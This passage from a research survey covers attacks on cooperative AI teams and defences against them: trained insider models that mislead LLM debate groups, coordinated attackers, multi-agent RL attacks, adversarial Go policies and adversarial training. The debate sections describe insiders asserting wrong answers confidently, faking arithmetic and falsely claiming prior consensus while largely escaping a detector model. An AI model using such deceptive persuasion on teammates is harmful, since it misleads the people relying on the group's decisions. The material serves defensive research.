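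The experiments used one small model and two-action games, and the players could not talk to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings for each game but mostly kept its partner's fixed. A stronger model might detect that it was earning less than it could guarantee itself. The method also depends on the partner retraining on the games it has just played.

### Learners that shape each other

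Extortioners earn little when they play each other. If both players use the rule from the earlier example, they eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so each earns 1 per round. Either could raise its payoff towards 1.8 by cooperating more. If both learn to cooperate more, each can approach 3.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that agents that took their partner's learning into account first learned to extort naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. This works because each agent is trained to increase its own reward. An insider rewarded for the team's failure has nothing to gain from cooperating.

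Groups that included both naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in joint defection. A learning-aware agent updates its policy only after a long series of episodes. If all agents do this, none sees another change during the series, so none discovers that its behaviour can influence what a partner learns. Naive learners update after every episode, which lets learning-aware agents observe that influence.

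Meulemans and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why LOLA agents cooperate. When a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, the partner it imagines stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape its opponent, and the two agents cooperate. When it looks many steps ahead, the imagined partner becomes a naive learner that is easy to exploit, so both agents try to extort each other and do badly.

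They also tested their method in a game where two players gather apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time away from gathering, and either player can freeze the other for a while. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier shaping methods. When paired with naive learners, the learning-aware agents got them to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods, because the river stayed cleaner and more apples grew.

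## Persuasion among language-model agents

Groups of language models often discuss a question before they settle on an answer. In the usual form of debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and reasons and may change its own answer. After a few rounds, the group decides by majority vote. An insider that wants to mislead the group can only join the discussion and argue for something false. It cannot poison the other models' training, which is already finished, and it has no access to their software.

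A change to a message, unlike a change to an image, has no natural size that could serve as a perturbation budget. Changing "the sum is 10" to "the sum is 12" makes the statement false by altering one character, but a French translation of the original would still be true even though most of the characters differ. Researchers therefore limit the number of hostile members, the number of rounds or the length of a message instead.

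The defender also has a different aim. An image classifier should give the same answer before and after a small change, but an agent in a debate should change its answer when it reads a good argument, and a false argument can look like a good one. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasive arguments with records of what had persuaded people. The models relied more than people did on overlap with the topic and signs of credibility, and less on novelty and emotion. This mismatch persisted even in the strongest model tested. An insider can make a false argument that stays on topic and sounds credible.

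### Early experiments with one persuader

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) set up debates among three copies of the same model. They gave one copy a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it every round to stick to it. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

Between the first and last of three rounds, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 groups fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, and the honest agents increasingly agreed with the adversary. GPT-4o groups resisted much better. Their accuracy changed by between −6 and +9 points, and agreement with the adversary fell on all four sets of questions.

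Agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even when debates ran to nine rounds. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped with most models.

When the adversary drafted several arguments and a second model picked the most convincing, GPT-4o groups lost a further 7.6 points on the questions about misconceptions. But Amayuelas and colleagues did not train any model to persuade.

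### Training an insider

In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (May 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues trained an insider for a simple agreement game. Four agents start at random whole-number positions from 0 to 20. In each round, every agent sends a short message and chooses its next position. The three honest agents succeed if they all reach the same position within ten rounds.

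Groups of GPT-4o agents reached agreement in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% when the insider had only a hostile prompt, and 83% when the insider was trained. Each condition had 500 games, so the gap between the two insiders could easily be due to chance. The results also varied with the personalities assigned to the honest agents. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, agreement rose from 82% without an attacker to 96% with the trained insider. The trained insider chose only its position, and a template supplied the words, so the experiment hardly tested persuasion.

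Three of the same researchers took part in a much stronger study that November. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained the insider's messages as well. The insider sees what any member sees and has transcripts of earlier discussions. It also knows the honest agents' instructions but not their parameters.

The attack starts by training a small language model on the transcripts to imitate the honest agents. Given the discussion so far, the model predicts an honest agent's reply. The insider then practises on the model to learn which messages change its answers. In a real debate, the insider drafts several messages and sends the one that the model predicts will work best.

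The adversary uses the imitation much as an attack on images uses the gradient, to find which changes would do the most harm. After the first round of a debate, the imitation correctly predicted an honest agent's next answer 82.7% of the time. Asking the real agent's model a second time matched the recorded answer only slightly more often, at 84.7%.

#### Preventing agreement

Ju and colleagues used the same agreement game, with honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. One agent was stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral.

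| Insider | Groups that agreed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 45.8% |
| Hostile prompt only | 32.4% |
| Random positions | 30.4% |
| Always the end of the line farthest from the others | 24.4% |
| Learned positions, untrained wording | 23.2% |
| Learned positions and messages | 14.0% |

Persuasion accounts for only part of the fall in agreement from 46% to 14%. An insider that always went to the far end of the line caused two-thirds of that fall without any skilled argument. Training the messages as well as the positions lowered agreement by about nine points.

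The baseline was also weak, since more than half of the groups failed to agree even without an attack. But the same insider, without retraining, disrupted groups that normally reached agreement. It cut agreement from 95.5% to 20.7% with Qwen2.5-32B and from 92.1% to 28.8% with Mistral Small. Agreement fell less with Gemma 3 12B, from 94.1% to 75.3%.

More time helped the group only partly. In groups with four honest agents and up to 50 rounds, 64.4% agreed without an attack and 35.0% with one.

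#### Winning a debate

Persuasion mattered more in debates. Three honest agents and the insider discussed 400 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and only the honest agents' final answers counted. Their accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. The best earlier attack, a persuader called P-RL that was also trained by reinforcement learning, lowered it to 42.8%. An untrained model with the same hostile instructions lowered it to 61.0%, so most of the drop came from training the insider and letting it choose among drafts.

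On medical questions that neither the new insider nor P-RL had trained on, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 33.7% with the new insider and to 45.3% with P-RL. This comparison somewhat favours the new insider, which had trained on other questions from the same collection. On 50 questions of the kind P-RL had trained on, the two were about equally effective when both could choose among drafts.

In one debate, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. The insider wrote out the addition correctly but gave the result as 12. An honest agent that had already answered 10 accepted this calculation and changed its answer. The insider also learned to assert wrong answers confidently and to claim that the group had already agreed on them.

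The honest agents were easy targets in some ways. They had to reply in one to three sentences, which left little room to check a calculation, and the researchers had told one of the three to be extremely suggestible. But that agent cannot account for the whole result, because even if it got every question wrong, the two neutral agents averaged at most 38% correct.

Another copy of Qwen3.5-9B read each finished debate and tried to name the insider. It succeeded in 13.0% of debates with the new insider and 58.7% of those with P-RL. It was a poor detector, since it also named an insider in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker. A stronger model might do better.

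### Defences against the trained insider

Ju and colleagues tested three filters that hide some messages from each honest agent. The first drops the dissenting answer with the least support, the second hides speakers less confident than the receiver, and the third drops messages that a verifier rates below the receiver's own. They also tried adversarial training, in which they trained the honest agents' model on attacked debates.

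| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Filter by support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Filter by confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Filter by verifier's rating | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The filters prevented less than half of the damage. They did no better in the agreement game, where between 14% and 23% of groups agreed under attack. The confidence filter raised agreement from 46% to 72% without an attack, but left it at 14% with the trained insider. The verifier lowered agreement to 25% even without an attack.

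Adversarial training almost completely restored accuracy in debates. For each attacked discussion, the researchers sampled several replies from the honest agents' model. They trained the model to prefer replies that matched the answer the same agent had given without an attacker, and did not supply the correct answers. The training used attacks by an earlier version of the insider, but it also protected against P-RL, with an accuracy of 68.1%.

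An agent could resist these attacks by never changing its mind, but that would defeat the purpose of a debate. The training didn't lower accuracy in debates without an attacker, so it probably did not make the agents too stubborn to cooperate on these questions. This accuracy figure does not measure whether they would still accept a correction from a better-informed teammate.

Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against any of the defences, including adversarial training. This could matter a lot, because when Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated runner against one adversary, a newly trained adversary beat it by other means. Ju and colleagues also tested only one insider at a time and used small models, with 4 billion parameters for the insider and 9 billion for the honest agents in the main experiments.

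### Attackers that act together

Two attackers inside a group can make a false answer look as though it has independent support. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put two attackers in each group of five agents. Each attacker read the other's argument and endorsed it if a language model judged it strong. Otherwise, the attacker tried a new argument.

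Groups chose the correct answer 35.67% of the time when the attackers worked separately and 30.33% when they cooperated, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. Nearly three-quarters of this difference came from GPT-5-Nano, a small version of GPT-5. Its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 53.5% to 39.25%, while Qwen-Plus's fell only from 73.75% to 72%.

The low scores partly reflect the voting rule. The two attackers also voted, both for the same wrong answer, so they needed to persuade only one of the three honest agents to get a majority. In Ju and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the insider had no vote and had to persuade two agents.

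Luo and colleagues propose a defence called STAR, in which a verifier, also a language model, labels each sentence of a message true or false, gives its confidence in the label and writes a correction for anything false. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the verifier's confidence values for the agent's sentences labelled false. If one message has two such sentences, with confidence 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 1.2. When the score exceeds a threshold, the other agents receive the message with the corrections included, and the group ignores that agent's vote.

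One question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The correct answer was "concert", and the attackers' target answer was "building". An attacker explained that the building needed power for the lights and sound, and that a concert could not go ahead without it. The verifier accepted both sentences and rejected only the conclusion that the building was the fundamental reason, with a confidence of 0.4. A defence that judged the message as a whole could easily have missed this error or discarded the accurate parts along with it.

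STAR raised the share of correct answers by an average of 36.76 percentage points across separate and cooperating attackers. Correcting messages contributed more than ignoring suspects' votes. With GPT-3.5 under a cooperative attack, the score on general-knowledge questions was 29.5% without a defence, 48.25% when the group only ignored suspects' votes, 71.5% when it only corrected messages, and 77% when it did both.

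STAR roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. It also depends on the verifier having correct information, so some of the gain may come from the verifier helping to answer the questions. STAR's lead was less clear on logic puzzles, where a defence that isolates suspicious agents sometimes did better. Ju and colleagues did not test STAR, so its effect on a trained persuader is unknown.

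### Network position and team structure

An insider also needs a way to reach the agents it wants to mislead. Ju and colleagues placed five honest agents and one insider in different networks, in which agents could see only their direct neighbours. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed within 20 rounds:

| Network and position of insider | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 38.4% | 17.7% |
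| Ring | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Middle of a line | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| End of a line | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Centre of a star | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Outer point of a star | 80.4% | 88.1% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that the insider does most harm when it is connected to every honest agent. This is true in percentage points, but groups in a ring rarely agreed even without an insider. In a ring, the insider prevented 84% of the agreement that would otherwise have occurred, compared with 54% when everyone was connected. The insider had no harmful effect when it had only one neighbour. At the outer point of a star, that neighbour was a stubborn honest agent in the centre, whose position the others could adopt.

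Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared team structures on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. One agent in each team made errors. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to one another. In hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compares the work of several others, it fell by only 5.5%. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, of 12.1% and 9.2%, depending on how the errors were introduced.)

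Only two existing systems represented each structure, and they differed in other ways, such as the number of agents. The faulty agent in the hierarchical teams was also a subordinate and never made the final decision. The star network suggests that a hostile agent at the centre would be far more dangerous. Huang and colleagues found that, in two of the systems, errors by an agent that gave instructions did more harm than errors by one that carried them out.

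The faulty agents had no training in persuasion, but a few words could still hide an error. All six systems accepted faulty code with a comment next to it that the bug had been corrected.

Huang and colleagues also tested telling every agent to challenge questionable work and adding an inspector to correct messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. They worked less well in Luo and colleagues' experiments with deliberate attackers. When the attackers cooperated with each other, the changes raised the share of correct answers by 20 to 42 percentage points with GPT-3.5, but by at most 9 points with Qwen-Plus or GPT-5-Nano.

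### Whether stronger models resist better

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to persuade. GPT-4o resisted persuasion better than GPT-3.5 in 2024, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. But the insider that Ju and colleagues trained did more damage to groups running Qwen2.5-32B than to groups running the 14B version, which still agreed 52.7% of the time.

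Many debate experiments use the same model for attackers and victims, so a stronger model makes both sides stronger. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker and victim models separately. They put one model in a group with two copies of another and told the single model either to help or to defend a wrong answer. They measured how many of the copies' correct answers became wrong after one exchange, compared with a group of three identical honest models.

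A hostile member that was weaker than its victims at the task raised this share by 0.36 points on average, while a stronger one raised it by 10.16. The effect therefore depends partly on how strong a model is relative to its attacker. The stronger attackers may also have been better at following hostile instructions. In one comparison, GPT-OSS-120B kept to the wrong answer 99.75% of the time, compared with 68.54% for the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

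A strong teammate is also the one most worth listening to. The gain from an honest teammate was roughly proportional to

(its lead in accuracy) × (the chance that a mistaken agent adopts its correct answer).

Both factors have to be fairly large for the group to benefit. After four rounds with an honest GPT-OSS-120B, two copies of Qwen-7B were 21.4 points more accurate than they would have been in a group made up only of Qwen-7B. When the same teammate was hostile, they were 6.2 points less accurate.

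Weaker attackers still did harm over a longer discussion. By the fourth round on questions that required several facts, a hostile Qwen-7B had lowered the accuracy of two copies of the stronger Gemma 3 12B by 4.5 points. A hostile copy of Gemma had lowered it by 9.5 points.

Training can make up for an attacker's smaller size. Nilayam and colleagues used only prompted adversaries, and the untrained insider in Ju and colleagues' experiments also did little harm, lowering debate accuracy by about eight points. Once trained and allowed to choose among drafts, the same 4-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by more than 43 points against honest agents over twice its size. None of these group experiments included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so it is unclear how well those models would resist an insider trained against them.

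## Adversarial training for teams

The standard way to harden an image classifier is to attack it throughout its training. The classifier labels altered images, gets some of them wrong, and adjusts its parameters to get them right. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave this method, called adversarial training, its usual form in 2017:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change δ within the budget ε that raises the loss J the most. The outer part is ordinary training, which chooses the parameters θ that keep the loss low on average despite the attack. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so researchers usually approximate it with several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

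For a weighted sum, the inner maximum is easy to compute. With the earlier three-feature classifier's weights of (2, −3, 4), an adversary with a budget of 0.05 could lower the score of 0.2 by 0.45 and change the answer. With weights (2, −1, 0), the same input would score 0.6 and the adversary could lower the score by only 0.15. But the classifier would no longer use the third feature. If that feature is informative, the classifier will get more unaltered inputs wrong, which is one way robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy.

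### The team version

A team has no correct labels, so its return takes the place of the loss:

max over π of min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

Here π is the team's joint policy and ν is the attacker's policy. The attacker's budget might limit how many agents it attacks and how often. In practice, researchers add the attacker to the simulator, where it alters agents' observations or replaces their actions, and the team learns from the resulting rewards.

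If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the team faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP in which the attacks are part of the environment. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves this for an attacker that alters both observations and actions. Any joint policy has the same value in the attacked task as in an ordinary task with suitably changed observations, transitions and rewards. QMIX and similar methods therefore need no modification to train a team under attack. The equivalence does not help if the real attacker behaves differently from the simulated one.

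### What the simulated attacker does

The simplest method copies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). At each step, it picks one agent at random and changes every number in that agent's observation by 0.1, in whichever direction makes the agent's chosen action look worse. ATLA, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 for single agents, uses a second learner instead of a formula. That learner chooses the changes and receives the negative of the victims' reward, so it can find changes that cause harm many steps later.

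ERNIE, the defence in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, adds a penalty to each agent's training loss:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( π(o + δ), π(o) ),

where D measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the altered observation and the true one. If a tiny change makes an agent 40% likely to shoot instead of 90%, the penalty is large even if the change would have cost the team nothing. A similar quantity appears in Zhang and colleagues' limit on how much return false observations can cost a single agent, so a smoother policy has a better worst case. But smoothness can be a handicap when a small difference matters, such as whether an enemy is just inside or just outside firing range.

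ROMANCE, which Lei Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, trains a team against attackers that interfere with its agents' actions. The attackers choose when to attack and which agent to target, then force that agent to take the action to which it assigns the lowest value. A team trained against a single attacker might learn to handle only that attacker's strategy, so ROMANCE evolves a population of attackers, favouring those that are both harmful and different from one another.

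### Attacking the agents that help

ROMANCE's attackers target one agent at a time, which leaves its teammates free to protect it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that also targets those teammates. It first forces a randomly chosen agent to take the action with the lowest team value. For the next three steps, it does the same to the teammates that respond most strongly.

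The attack finds those teammates by first calculating how much the first strike lowered the team value. It then simulates one training step in response to that drop and picks the agents whose action probabilities would change the most. Another network predicts the next 20 steps, so the attack tends to begin when the whole sequence would do the most harm.

Lee and colleagues trained StarCraft teams with several methods, all based on QMIX. The table shows average win rates over six battles:

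| Trained against | No attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random actions | 99.3% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ERNIE's penalty | 99.1% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE's attackers | 97.0% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack | 99.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Training against Wolfpack protected teams better than training with ROMANCE, even against ROMANCE's own attackers. More surprisingly, teams trained with occasional random actions withstood Wolfpack, which was unfamiliar to both groups, slightly better than teams trained against ROMANCE's more sophisticated evolved attackers (second row).

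Training on a weaker attack also produced more robust teams than training on the most harmful one. Choosing the first victim at random worked better than choosing the one whose failure would harm the team most, probably because the team met a greater variety of situations. In a battle with eight marines, three follow-up victims worked better than four, because the attack with four was so severe that the team learned less.

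### Breaking the team in two

In 2026, three of the same researchers showed that Wolfpack training had its own weakness. Their interaction-breaking attack divides the team into two groups and tries to stop the groups from coordinating with each other, instead of looking for the actions that reduce the team's reward.

The attack measures coordination by mutual information. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two groups' actions, o₁′ what the first group observes next, and τ the history so far. Then

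I(o₁′, a₁; a₂ | τ) = I(o₁′; a₂ | a₁, τ) + I(a₁; a₂ | τ).

The first term on the right measures how much the first group's next observations reveal about the second group's actions. The second measures how closely the two groups' actions are related. This attack is designed to remove influence between the groups, whereas Adversarial Minority Influence, the attack by a hostile teammate, was designed to increase one agent's influence over the others. This attack uses a separate method for each term.

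The attack reduces the first term by hiding the other group. It estimates how much can be learned about the other group's actions from each number in an agent's observation, then sets the most informative numbers to zero. In the "8m" battle, with eight marines on each side, an agent cut off from its seven teammates loses 35 of the 80 numbers it observes, which turned out to be the ones that describe those teammates. During training, the attack hides each group from the other.

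To reduce the second term, the attack sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with those that reveal least about what the larger group is doing. In 8m, this makes marines retreat when they should advance. In MMM, where each side has infantry and one flying medical unit, it makes the medical unit leave instead of healing.

The training program draws a new split at the start of every episode. It randomly picks the size of the smaller group, from zero up to a maximum of at most half the team, and then its members. The maximum in 8m is four, so about a fifth of the episodes have no split. The maximum probability of an attack on actions starts low. The program raises it by a tenth each time the team's average success rate reaches 80%, until the probability reaches 1.

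The table shows win rates in 8m:

| Trained against | No attack | FGSM | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% | 75.7% | 70.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| FGSM | 98.0% | 96.5% | 86.4% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| ATLA | 92.7% | 90.3% | 74.0% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| ERNIE's penalty | 96.9% | 90.7% | 83.4% | 26.7% | 6.2% |
| ROMANCE's attackers | 98.1% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 33.3% | 11.0% |
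| Wolfpack | 96.5% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| Interaction-breaking | 99.3% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% |

The rival methods did well against the attacks they had trained on but lost about 85% or more of their games against the new one. Interaction-breaking training held up against all the attacks, although Wolfpack training was better against Wolfpack. The last column can't be compared directly with the FGSM column, because erasing 35 numbers is a far larger change than moving each by 0.1.

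#### One fighter short

A fairer test disables one ally, so that it stands still for the whole battle. None of the teams had trained for exactly this. In the 8m scenario, the QMIX team without adversarial training won 13.3% of its games, the Wolfpack-trained team 25.4%, and the team with interaction-breaking training 87.0%. In recorded games, this last team's healthy marines held the front line while the damaged ones fell back, and then they all shot at the same enemy.

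This test also helps to interpret the 0% win rate in the 2020 attack by Lin and colleagues, who had no run in which the victim stood still. The 2026 paper includes one, for another evenly matched five-on-five battle. An ordinary QMIX team won 97.6% of those games with everyone active and none with one ally disabled, so losing one fighter can be enough to explain a 0% win rate. Interaction-breaking training raised the win rate with a disabled ally to 81.7%.

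#### Missing signals and noisy ones

The researchers also checked whether noise in the style of image attacks could replace the masking. They selected the same inputs but added noise to them instead of setting them to zero:

| Change to the selected inputs in training | 8m | MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| FGSM noise | 38.5% | 77.6% |

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents 88.4% and 88.7% as win rates with one ally disabled. Its full results list those figures under the interaction-breaking attack and give 87.0% and 92.7% with one ally disabled, so the label may be wrong. Masking has the higher win rate in both pairs.

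A likely reason is that small changes don't remove the information. Suppose an input is 1 when a teammate is attacking and 0 when it is retreating. An FGSM budget of 0.1 can turn these values into 0.9 and 0.1. An agent can easily learn to tell these apart, which makes it better at reading a distorted signal. Masking turns both values into 0, so the agent has to learn what to do when it doesn't know what its teammate is doing.

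Training a team against small-norm attacks copied from image classification will therefore prepare it for noisy information about its members but not for losing that information. The type of noise had a less consistent effect. Random noise was much better than FGSM noise in 8m and somewhat worse in MMM, where results with random noise varied widely between training runs.

The gains also shrink in less predictable settings. In a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark, which changes the units and starting positions from game to game, the attack cut the win rate of an ordinary team of five Terran (human) units from 60.9% to 10.9%. Interaction-breaking training raised the win rate to 78.1% without the attack and 48.8% with it, so the team still lost more than half its games under attack.

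### What the training costs

Some of these methods take much longer to train than others. The table shows the average time each method took to train a StarCraft team for a total of 10 million steps:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| QMIX without attacks | 47 |
| ERNIE | 51 |
| FGSM | 55 |
| Interaction-breaking | 56 |
| ROMANCE | 100 |
| Wolfpack | 100 |
| ATLA | 106 |

ATLA and ROMANCE have to train attackers as well as the team, and Wolfpack needs a network to predict the course of the battle. Interaction-breaking training takes less computation because it scores each input once and reuses the scores for every split.

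Most of these teams lost little or no performance in games without an attack, unlike most adversarially trained image classifiers. The main exception in Lee and colleagues' comparison was RARL, an older method whose attacker keeps adapting to the team during training. Its teams won 92.5% of games without an attack, compared with 98.7% for plain QMIX. Its results in one battle varied so much that one of the five training runs had probably gone badly wrong.

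These battles may be too easy to reveal small losses, since ordinary teams already win nearly all of them. In the harder benchmark, interaction-breaking training improved performance when there was no attack, perhaps because agents came to depend less on particular teammates. Peng and colleagues found the opposite when they retrained a StarCraft team against hostile bystanders. Their attackers' behavior gave the team reason to be wary of others, which a masked or disabled teammate does not do.

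Adversarial training is also not designed for teams that fail without an attacker. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such failures by finding situations in which teammates' estimates of future reward differ.

### Learning whom to guard against

Wariness costs less if agents direct it only at teammates who deserve it. Li and colleagues built this idea into the min-max formula with the Bayesian defence described earlier, in which each agent estimates which teammate is hostile. Let θ say who is hostile, if anyone, and let V_θ be the team's expected return in that case. Earlier defences can be written as

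max over π of E[ min over ν of V_θ ],  with θ drawn from p(θ).

The probabilities p(θ) are fixed before the episode starts. Li and colleagues replace them with p(θ | H), where H is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let the policy depend on this belief.

In the earlier example of a stranger, trusting earns 10 with a willing partner and 0 with a saboteur, while guarding earns 4 and 1. If the chance of a saboteur is 10%, trusting earns 9 on average and guarding earns 3.7. An agent that never updates this estimate will keep trusting. In the earlier formation example, a teammate that left the formation twice raised the estimate from 10% to 53% and then to 92%. At 53%, trusting is still better, at 4.7 against 2.4. At 92%, trusting earns only 0.8 and guarding earns 1.24, so an agent that updates its estimate switches to guarding.

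Li and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a policy based on updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst adversary as one based on the starting probabilities. This may not hold in a short battle, which could end before the agents have worked out who is hostile. They also showed that the best policies may have to be random, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. During training, the adversary learns faster than the team, so it stays close to the most harmful response to the team's current policy.

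Li and colleagues used a harder main test than those for Wolfpack and interaction-breaking training, which used the same kinds of attack with new random seeds. They froze each finished team and trained a new adversary to control each member in turn. In StarCraft, four marines fought three, so the sides were even once one of the four turned hostile. Under attack, the defended team's reward stayed close to the maximum possible, and the team did about as well as one that was told who the adversary was.

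The defence also worked when an adversary falsified one agent's observations, although the team had not trained for that. False observations do harm only by changing what the victim does, and the team had learned to cope with anything one member might do. But RMAAC, which trains teams against false observations, failed when an adversary controlled a member's actions. Training against hostile actions may therefore be the more general approach, as long as the adversary attacks only one agent.

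### Attackers that adapt

The main objection to all these results is that a defence can stop known attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. This has happened repeatedly with image classifiers. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not work this way. The seven defences still had adversarial examples, and by searching for them in other ways the three researchers defeated six of the defences completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 further defences whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

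Go offers a cleaner test, because the best programs play far better than people and a player has few legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The adversary, trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Yet it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. People can learn to carry out this cyclic attack, and they can easily teach a beginner to avoid it.

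Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the cyclic attack to its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the adversary.
- They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

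The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for it to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | New adversary's method | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Giving KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones | 512 | 91% |
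| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic attack, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic attack, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but further training with 8% of the computation used to train that version brought the adversary's win rate back up to as much as 92%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. People found them no harder to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular shapes rather than the general danger.

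The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computation they required. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The researchers suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work if new ones could be found with less computation.

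No Go program appears to have passed such a test by late 2026. KataGo's software now supports transformers, but the results from 2024 suggest that changing the network alone will not remove the weakness.

A cooperative team is probably harder to defend than a Go program, because an adversary can attack it through observations, messages and teammates' behaviour. Most team defences have also faced weaker tests. Ju and colleagues, for example, did not test their adversarially trained debaters against an insider retrained to beat them. Even Li and colleagues, who did test their defence against new adversaries, did not put it through repeated rounds of people trying to break it.

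*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tested rounds of attack and defence on a single humanoid robot, with AI agents taking turns to improve each side. When the defender limited how fast the robot's reported position could change, a later attack falsified the position slowly enough to stay under the limit. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal. With the defences running, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 trials against those 30 attacks. It also failed in 16 of 30 trials against the other 10, which had been harmless without a defence. The defences caused no failures when there was no attack, so some of them may have caused failures by reacting to otherwise harmless attacks.

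Results with language models are more encouraging, though they concern requests for harmful content and not joint decisions. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacker and a defender model together, then testing the defender against attacks adapted to it. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it gets through, fell from 45.0% before the training to 7.2% after it. The success rate of GCG, which uses the target model's gradients, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

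*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view of the field as a whole, calling adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense." It says that developers have made their models much harder to attack, but that experts and automated attacks still get through consistently. Adversarial training cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried, so some researchers combine it with smoothing, which can certify robustness to attacks within a stated budget.

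## Smoothing, voting and filtering as defences

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. The budget can limit how far an adversary changes an observation, as in research on image classifiers, or how many members lie, as in research on computer networks. Other defences try to identify and ignore liars but offer no proof.

### Randomised smoothing

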